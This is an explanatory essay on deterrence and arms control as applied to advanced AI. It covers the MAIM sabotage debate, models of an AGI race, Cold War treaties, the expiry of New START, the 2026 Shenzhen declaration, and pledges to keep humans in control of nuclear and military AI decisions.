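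Suppose the rival gains 100 if it succeeds, gains nothing if it stops, and loses 10 in wasted money if it is sabotaged. It should continue unless the chance of sabotage is above 91 percent. If it would lose 100 because the attacker also destroys expensive data centres and kills skilled staff, it should stop once the chance passes 50 percent. More destructive sabotage is therefore a better deterrent, but it also makes the rival more likely to retaliate.

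Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if its opponents reserved the worst sabotage for an intelligence recursion. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, the others would at least know its intentions. This inference is doubtful, because a state with no plans for domination also has good reason to protect billions of dollars' worth of equipment from an opponent that has threatened to destroy it.

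Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the rival would believe the threat. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. China's leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same ambiguous threat of retaliation as proof that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. If that threat deters attacks on American power stations, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

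Governments may also fail to see the danger, or lack public support for acting on it. Training AI is a normal business activity, whereas firing missiles at a data centre would look like an outrage. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services already routinely spy on foreign laboratories and prepare cyberattacks. They add that norms change with circumstances, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

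Whether the response would stay limited depends partly on which methods of sabotage still work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. If companies use AI to fix vulnerabilities in their software, cyberattacks may become harder still, and missiles could be the only option left. A government might then fire on a data centre that it wrongly believed housed a dangerous training run.

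Hendrycks and Khoja say that the alternative is no safer. They argue that without a recognised set of smaller steps, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both a race and a deterrence regime could lead to nuclear escalation, and say they can't determine which is more dangerous.

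### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Punishment after an attack | Prevention before a project is finished |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A gradual change in who does the research |
| What a state has to detect | Missiles in flight | Progress inside laboratories and software |
| What an attack destroys | Weapons that take years to replace | Computers, but not every copy of a model or method |
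| What makes it stable | Weapons that survive an attack | Projects that remain open to sabotage |

In the terms that Schaub and others use, nuclear deterrence rests mainly on punishment, while MAIM rests mainly on denial. Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM needs both sides to stay ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia.

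Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid. They think a closer comparison is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which also aims to prevent a capability rather than punish its use. The methods are similar, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia do.

Exposed AI projects create pressure to attack early because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reaches superintelligence may be able to block every later attack, so its rivals have to act before then. Arnold warns of a spiral of early attacks, much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The pressure from exposed missiles is somewhat different. A state that loses its missiles in a first strike may have nothing left to fire, whereas a state that loses a data centre can still sabotage its rival's, because its hackers and missiles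 are elsewhere.

The two camps draw opposite conclusions about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, promise not to attack China's, and keep up in AI so that the United States never becomes desperate. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), drawing on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

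Mazarr's advice follows from his view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single advance lets one side dominate. In that case, a protected data centre is little threat to anyone. But if a single project could give its owner control over everyone else, rivals would have only a short time to stop it once work on its protection began, and they might attack before that work was finished. Mazarr also wants a state to keep many ways of retaliating, which makes sense in either case because forces that can survive an attack reduce the fear of falling behind.

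### A race in which waiting is not safe

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finance researcher David Tan (2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which nobody can stop a rival's project. AGI roughly means AI that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. Tan argues that fear of a shared disaster can restrain nuclear powers but not the participants in this race.

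Two states each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, q the probability that the system is safe, and D the harm to each state if it isn't. In the simplest version, the loser gets none of the prize, and an unsafe system harms both states equally. The expected payoffs are

deploying first = qV − (1 − q)D − I

letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − q)D.

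The term (1 − q)D appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever qV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, q is 0.5 and D is 100. A state prefers deploying first to coming second once V passes 20, but it expects deploying first to be better than nobody deploying only once V passes 120. If V is 60, deploying first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so both states race even though both expect to be worse off than if neither had. Tan calls the range between the two limits, here 20 to 120, the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 1,020, so a worse disaster widens the region without making either state less willing to race.

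Tan then applies the same reasoning to a nuclear standoff, with q as the chance that a first strike disarms the rival. Waiting is now worth 0, because a rival that fears retaliation won't attack. With the numbers from the example above, a state should strike only if V is above 120, or above 1,020 with the larger D, so the threat of a worse disaster does restrain it.

The contrast comes mainly from what Tan assumes about waiting. In the AGI race, a state that waits will certainly see its rival deploy. In the nuclear standoff, it will certainly be left in peace. If r is the probability that the rival deploys when the state waits, the state should go first only if

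V > [I + (1 − r)(1 − q)D] / q.

With D at 100, the threshold is 20 if r is 1, 70 if r is 0.5, and 120 if r is 0. When V is 60, the state should therefore race only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to deploy. Even a small chance of restraint makes the decision depend on the size of the disaster. If r is 0.9, for example, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 30 to 120.

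Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given because he is modelling a race already under way. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The assumption that waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff can also fail, as Ellsberg's threshold showed, if a government expects an attack and thinks it could disarm its rival.

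The result also depends on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the loser received half the prize, neither state would gain by going first at any value of V. A losing state that kept a working nuclear deterrent, or could steal the winner's model, would get some of the prize, though perhaps less than half.

The race gets worse if each state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks it has a 60 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 50 percent chance. With D at 100, the state would rather deploy first at any positive V, because it expects that doing so would lower the risk for everyone. D no longer cancels out in this case, but a larger D gives the state more reason to hurry.

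In the model, a state that can see that its rival is years from AGI can slow down and work on safety, but if it learns that the rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. Sabotage would give it an alternative to rushing. A reliable threat that lowered r from 1 to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 20 to 70, so a state facing a prize worth 60 would wait. If the sabotage might fail or lead to war, the state would have to weigh that danger against the danger of racing.

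### Whether restraint changes the rival's choice

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in a country's own interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them. The table gives the payoff to one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

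The payoff when both rivals race is set lower because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war and loss of control over AI. If AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. Laws and international agreements also take time. Much safety research only helps if someone can stop development when a test reveals a danger, which is hard to do in a race.

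Racing alone has a lower payoff because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. To do so, it would probably need a large lead, which rivals could reduce by theft or sabotage. A very fast intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

On the revised numbers alone, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. The argument for restraint works only if a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim it does. If the rival would race with 90 percent probability against a racing state but only 50 percent against one that held back, holding back is worth 1.5 on average and racing 1.2. If restraint lowered the rival's probability only to 80 percent, holding back would be worth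 0.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so these averages illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate real stakes.

Tan agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that a race could leave everyone worse off, but makes different assumptions about how far one state can influence the other. In 2025, the two philosophers thought that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. They warned that a government that treated the race as inevitable could convince its rival to start one.

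## How a standoff can lead to negotiation

If an arms race leaves both sides worse off than mutual restraint would, they have a reason to negotiate even though they remain enemies. Whether they do depends on what each side expects to gain by waiting and whether it can trust the other's promises.

### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control on this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They called its essential feature "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies in how each side arms itself. The idea was unusual, Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, because most people had treated disarmament and military policy as separate or even opposed, and an American who claimed to share an interest with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism. Even hardliners accepted that the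 two countries might agree about something, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that they had strong reasons to cooperate on weapons, where they seemed most opposed, because both would lose a war that began from fear of a first strike.

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling argued that cooperating with a potential enemy could improve a country's own military position. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 paper, noted that by some measures an arms control agreement might not reduce armaments at all. For example, two states that replaced exposed missiles with the same number of submarine missiles would both be safer.

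The argument works best for wars that start from fear. Jervis points out that the Second World War followed attempts to conciliate an aggressive state, and making such a state's forces safer could encourage it. But he adds that even bitter enemies cooperate a little. For example, Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other during that war, though one or both may have misjudged the benefit of using it.

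### Hidden information and broken promises

War is costly, so rational governments should usually be able to settle. Fearon identifies two main obstacles. One is hidden information. A state with a secret weapon, for example, may demand more than its rival will concede, and the rival will suspect it of exaggerating its strength.

The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to make a promise its rival can trust. Suppose A and B have 100 a year to divide for ten years. A war would cost each side 50 and give the winner everything that remains. Each has an even chance of winning today, but in a year A's chance will be only 10 percent. An even split would give each side 500 over the ten years, while a war today would give each 450 on average.

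From the second year, however, A could expect only 40 from fighting, so B would need to offer only slightly more than that for the remaining nine years. Even if B gave A the whole 100 in the first year, A would end up with about 140. A therefore fights now, although both would do better with the even split. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from B's inability to make a binding promise, not from the shift in power alone.

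An arms limit could save the bargain by slowing B's growth. If A's chance of winning never fell below 45 percent, A could expect 355 from fighting in the second year, and B would have to offer it at least that much. With 100 from the first year, A would have 455 and B would have 545, and both amounts are more than the 450 each could expect from a war today. So a rising power can gain from limiting its own growth if its rival would otherwise attack.

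### When the two sides are ready to talk

In the 1980s, the political scientist William Zartman, who studied how civil wars and regional conflicts end, argued that enemies become willing to negotiate when they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which each believes it can't win by escalating and both find the deadlock painful. They also need to see a possible way out. Their beliefs matter more than the military facts, so a government that wrongly expects victory will not negotiate.

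To test the theory that conflicts become ready for talks when both sides feel stuck, an analyst has to show that they felt stuck beforehand, not infer it from the talks' success. That is difficult in a nuclear standoff, where the burden on each side is mainly spending and a small risk of catastrophe. A 1 percent yearly chance of a war that would do 1,000 units of damage is as bad on average as losing 10 units every year, but leaders may not feel that risk until after a near miss.

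These theories suggest four conditions for an agreement:

1. Neither side expects to win by force.
2. Both find the standoff costly or dangerous.
3. Some agreement would leave both better off.
4. Each can tell whether the other complies.

An agreement has to be better for both sides than continuing the standoff, which is a harder condition to meet than being better than war. Two nuclear powers may prefer almost any settlement to a nuclear war and still find no arms limit that both prefer to the standoff.

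Being able to detect cheating can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose an honest agreement would save a state 5 units, but it would lose 20 if its rival cheated in secret. It should sign only if it thinks cheating is less than 20 percent likely. If it could detect cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 2, that threshold would rise to about 71 percent. Detection helps much less if the state can't respond before its rival gains an advantage.

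### The Cuban crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Americans had far more long-range missiles and bombers, and both governments knew it. But President Kennedy's advisers told him that an air strike would destroy at most about 90 percent of the missiles they had found. The advisers didn't know that the Soviets had brought around 100 short-range nuclear weapons to the island, and they greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops there, so an invasion would have been even more dangerous than Kennedy thought.

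During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew he had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Neither he nor President Kennedy could expect to win without unacceptable losses, and both feared losing control. Jervis cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that Kennedy feared human error more than Khrushchev's intentions. At the height of the crisis, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes.

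Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade the island and his secret agreement to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", which was inexpensive, did not limit weapons and required no verification.

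The United States and the Soviet Union designed the test ban of August 1963 around what they could detect. A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive material that other countries can measure from outside the testing country, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on to conduct more than a thousand underground.

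The Cuban crisis supports Zartman's idea that a near disaster can make leaders ready to talk. It provides less evidence about whether they will limit their forces. The Soviet Union responded to its weak position partly by building more than a thousand intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade.

### Missile defences and SALT I

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other might build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that a second network of interceptors, the Tallinn line, could also stop missiles. The Tallinn line turned out to be a defence against aircraft, but by then the suspicion had helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile so that some would get through.

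Soviet leaders at first saw no problem with defences. When McNamara argued in 1967 that defences would force both countries to build more missiles, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defending one's people was moral. The Soviet position changed over the next few years, probably in part because the Americans began building a defence too. The US Senate let that programme, Safeguard, go ahead in 1969 by a single vote. Each government doubted that its own defences could stop a full attack, but could not be sure that the other's would stay as poor.

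The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced the treaty, also produced an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and spot the large radars that a defence needed, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

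SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Satellites couldn't count them, and the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and didn't want to give up its lead. Both countries at least doubled their strategic warheads during the 1970s. The same negotiators did reach agreement where both sides feared the future and could check compliance. Because limits on warheads faced both obstacles at once, it is unclear from this case whether the American lead or the difficulty of checking mattered more.

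### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe from mobile launchers deep inside Soviet territory. West European leaders feared that the United States would not risk its own cities to answer an attack limited to Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, of which 108 would be fast Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. At the same time, it offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

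The United States gave the Pershing II's range as about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Soviet officials believed that the missile could reach Moscow, perhaps in less than ten minutes, and kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. They therefore saw it as a first-strike weapon, although NATO described it as a way to reassure its allies.

Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began in November 1981. Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union already had hundreds and the United States had none in place, so Soviet leaders would have been giving up existing weapons in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones. They also had a reason to wait, because mass protests in Western Europe might stop the American deployment without any Soviet concession. That prospect ended on 22 November 1983, when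 the West German parliament approved the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

A simple version of Zartman's theory has trouble explaining the walkout. It came weeks after the Able Archer scare, when the standoff was unusually dangerous. Neither side could expect to win a nuclear war, and both were paying for new missiles. But Soviet leaders did not yet see an agreement they preferred to continued pressure, and returning to the talks right away would have meant accepting a public defeat.

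In January 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to resume negotiations, and the new talks opened in March, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a deal on the missiles in Europe wait for limits on Reagan's planned missile defence. The INF Treaty, signed that December, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846. Each allowed the other's inspectors onto its bases.

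One explanation is that the agreement resulted mainly from NATO's deployment, which turned planned missiles into real ones that the Soviet Union wanted removed. The final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 proposal, and the Soviet government had agreed to resume talks before Gorbachev became leader. A rival explanation is that Gorbachev's leadership mattered more. His predecessors had faced the same American missiles but refused to destroy all of their own. He also accepted intrusive inspections and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Jervis, writing about arms control under Gorbachev in general, thought changes inside the Soviet Union were more important than shifts in the balance of power or clever technical ideas.

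The deployment of US missiles in Europe probably gave the United States something to trade, and Gorbachev's leadership probably explains why the Soviet Union accepted the trade. Historians can't observe what he would have done without the missiles. But anyone who cites the INF Treaty as proof that building weapons leads to agreement also has to explain why the deployment first led the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks, and why the treaty came only four years later, under a new Soviet leader.

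### How New START expired

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026) describes Trump as rejecting the offer on the day the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) says that the United States never formally replied. The difference between these accounts was small in practice, because Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a new treaty instead.

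Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, which made compliance harder to check, but this was probably not the main obstacle. Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told ABC News that US intelligence could judge for itself whether Russia was keeping its promises, according to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

American officials doubted that the old limits still benefited the United States. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names China's nuclear build-up and Russia's war in Ukraine as key reasons for the failure to extend them. According to Liang, the senior American arms-control official Thomas DiNanno also complained that the treaty left out Russia's large stock of tactical nuclear weapons.

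The United States expects China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, up from roughly 200 in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. A third large arsenal makes equal limits much harder to agree on. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,500 and China has 600, the United States wants 2,100. Russia then wants 2,100 too, so the United States wants 2,700. Both countries can get what they want only if China has no warheads.

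This problem disappears if each country asks how many weapons it needs to retaliate instead of trying to match its rivals. According to the Atlantic Council, an analysis during President Obama's second term found that the United States could meet its main targeting goals with about a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed. That would be a little over 1,000 warheads, leaving some room to respond to China's buildup without adding more. But the analysis is more than a decade old, and if China builds as many weapons as current projections allow, the United States may eventually need more.

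Trump also seems to have thought that waiting would do little harm. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." For a while, he may have been able to get much of the benefit of the limits without signing anything. Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did. But such restraint can end quickly. Gottemoeller warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

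### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held the first three-way meeting of American, Russian and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

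The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that even a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to start regular talks among diplomats, officials and military experts, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but did not announce a timetable.

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, was more critical. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement about disarmament in January 2022. The five have also held formal nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks after the 2022 statement, which is a reason not to read much into the new one.

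China has less to gain from limits than the United States or Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A freeze at those levels would leave China far behind. China has traditionally insisted that the others make deep cuts first, though Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. Trump said on the morning of the summit that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He called such a cut "a hard thing", though if he described the offer correctly, the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China.

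American missile defence gives China another reason to hold back from negotiations. Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China and Russia jointly condemned the US Golden Dome system in May 2025. A government will want more missiles if it fears that a first strike could destroy many of those it has and that missile defences could then stop the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted more missiles for this reason before 1972. Their talks produced both the ABM Treaty and a freeze on launchers, but the Shenzhen declaration promised no limits on either defences or missiles.

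Measures that leave every weapon in place may be easier to agree on. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify each other before launching missiles. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia. China gave the United States notice of its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it has resisted a new formal commitment. China could also set up a round-the-clock communications centre like the American and Russian ones. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia.

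The article's most ambitious proposal is for China to join the United States and Russia in observing New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed this number even if it loads every launcher. The limit would therefore constrain China little, but it would not remove the American worry about facing two large arsenals at once. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

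Shenzhen is more like the hotline, which gave governments a way to communicate, than SALT I, which limited their weapons. All three governments say that nobody can win a nuclear war, but neither their words nor their weapons programmes show that they find the standoff painful enough to accept limits. Disputes over other issues can also end talks. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to a separate dialogue on AI.

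### Whether the leading state has anything to gain

A state that leads in military AI may see no reason to accept limits, because its rivals need them more and its advantage may grow every month without them. If its lead might eventually let it find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, accepting limits would mean giving up something very valuable.

States with a lead have often been unwilling to accept limits on it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed zones in which neither navy would hunt the other's missile submarines. The United States was much better at hunting them and was not interested. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was weak and a Soviet-style build-up seemed unlikely. The withdrawal had a downside, since Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo and several other new weapons as a response in 2018, but Russia took many years to produce them.

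Other leading states have accepted limits. In 1922 the United States could afford to build a larger navy than any other country, but it signed a treaty that gave Britain equality in battleships and Japan 60 percent as many. Congress didn't want to pay for the ships, and American codebreakers had learned how low a share Japan would accept. In 1963 McNamara defended the test ban partly because it would help the United States keep its lead. The Americans had more experience with underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. A limit can therefore appeal to a leading state if it slows its rivals more.

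Refusing a limit can also hurt the leader. The United States deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that these missiles could destroy most American silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the SALT negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences before the United States went ahead.

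Suppose such a lead is worth 10 a year while it lasts, and that once both sides have the weapon, each loses 10 a year because it is less safe. A limit that keeps the weapon from both is worth 0. Over 20 years, refusing the limit is the better choice only if the lead lasts more than ten years. With a five-year lead, the leading state gains 50 and then loses 150. But a president who looks only eight years ahead would count a gain of 50 and a loss of 30, and would refuse the limit. The leading state's objection may reflect short-term thinking as much as a real advantage.

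How long a lead in AI would last is much less certain. If rivals can copy or steal new methods within a year or two, the leading state would soon face the same systems it had refused to limit. If AI progress let it stay ahead for decades or permanently disarm its rivals, the comparison with multiple warheads would no longer apply, and the state could benefit from refusing limits, provided no rival attacked first.

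That last risk gives even a confident leader a reason to bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to developing superintelligence, and concludes that there is a serious risk rivals will attack before it gets there, more because the state can't make promises they trust than because of hidden information. Even if the leader sincerely promised not to exploit its advantage, its rivals could not enforce the promise later. A limit on the systems themselves could reassure rivals more than a promise about how the leader would use those systems.

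An offer to accept limits does not always lead to an agreement. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting all atomic energy under an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection and stop its own programme while trusting the Americans to disarm later. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949.

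Waiting for a larger lead may bring better terms, as NATO's deployment in Europe arguably did. But the Atlantic Council warns against waiting in the case of American nuclear forces, because most entirely new weapons could not enter service until the mid- to late 2030s and would provide no leverage before then. An AI lead might grow faster, but a larger lead also makes the leader's promises harder to trust. In the ten-year example, the limit prevented war only because it took effect while the weaker state still had at least a 45 percent chance of winning. If it had come after that chance fell to 10 percent, the weaker state would have had no good reason to wait for it.

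## Limits proposed and agreed for military AI

Rivals may agree to restrict how AI is used with their weapons even if they can't agree on how many weapons to keep. The limits now under discussion would protect different assumptions that deterrence depends on.

| Limit | Assumption it would protect | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on nuclear use | The rival will not launch because of a software error | Non-binding pledges, including by the United States, Britain, France and China |
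| No cyberattacks on nuclear command and control | The order to retaliate would get through | Proposals by researchers |
| Fewer submarine hunters, sensors or interceptors | Enough weapons would survive and reach their targets | No agreement since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 |
| Restrictions on autonomous weapons | A machine's mistake will not start a war | Talks on an international instrument, due to run until 2028 |

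### Human control over nuclear use

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every critical step in advising the president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's decision. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director on the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that this was the first such policy among the five officially recognised nuclear powers. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. Chris McGuire, another former official, had suggested the idea in 2021. He recalls that Pentagon staff found it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make such decisions.

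In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. The statement is also narrower than American policy, which covers the steps that inform a decision as well as the decision itself.

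McGuire thinks it would be a serious mistake to ban AI from nuclear command and control altogether, because AI could greatly improve early warning. He has a point, since software that reduced false alarms would make each alarm more trustworthy. But software that determines what counts as an alarm also influences what the president decides.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which goes beyond the final decision to use nuclear weapons and addresses the risks of building AI into their command, control and communications systems. The resolution is not binding, and most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it. To carry out a pledge about those systems, governments would have to discuss how they use AI in them, and Vaddi describes that use as a well-kept secret.

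The understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems broader, because it also covers conventional war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI" ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's name for AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions.

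Bessent also gave a weaker version in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that rule, a general could approve an operation once and leave machines to choose thousands of targets. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has defined a major military action or said how much human involvement is enough. The weaker version would probably allow the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon announced in September, which Frudd (2026) describes in *Bessent* as a way to expand the use of AI and drones.

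### When a person approves what nobody can check

In a hypothetical crisis, satellites and radars produce far more data than anyone can read in a few minutes. An AI system reduces the data to one page, which states that an attack is almost certain and lists three possible responses. The officers on duty can't trace how the system reached its conclusion. The president, who has six minutes to decide, picks one of the three and gives the order.

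A person made the decision, so the launch complies with the 2024 statement and with both of Bessent's versions. It may even comply with the 2022 American policy, because an officer read the page before passing it on.

Daryl Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a computer-generated menu that leaves out better options, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

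How much protection a person provides against a mistaken launch depends on what else that person can learn. A president who sees only the summary might reject ten out of 100 false warnings, but might reject 90 if a radar crew with its own instruments can call to say it sees nothing. A human is in control in both cases, but a president with only the summary would approve nine times as many mistaken launches.

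The radar crew may need several more minutes. A government whose forces would mostly survive an attack can wait for the crew's call, but one with exposed forces may feel it has to fire on the summary alone. The same pledge therefore gives the first government much more real control than the second.

According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report written by AI almost led to war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. This claim is hard to assess without knowing who believed the report and what they were about to do.

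Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, objects that if a president has five minutes to choose a nuclear response, the situation is terrible with or without AI. He thinks the best case for AI may be that it makes such a moment less likely. This is a good reason to use AI in early warning, but it doesn't make an unverifiable summary any safer when a president has to decide that quickly.

A stricter pledge could require at least one source of evidence that no AI system has processed, and give a named officer the power to stop a launch order until someone has looked at it. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. Ending prompt retaliation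 would help most in the hard case, because the president would have more than six minutes, but an exposed government would find it the hardest change to accept. It is also unclear whether outside auditors could check a pledge about software at all.

### Keeping cyberattacks away from nuclear command

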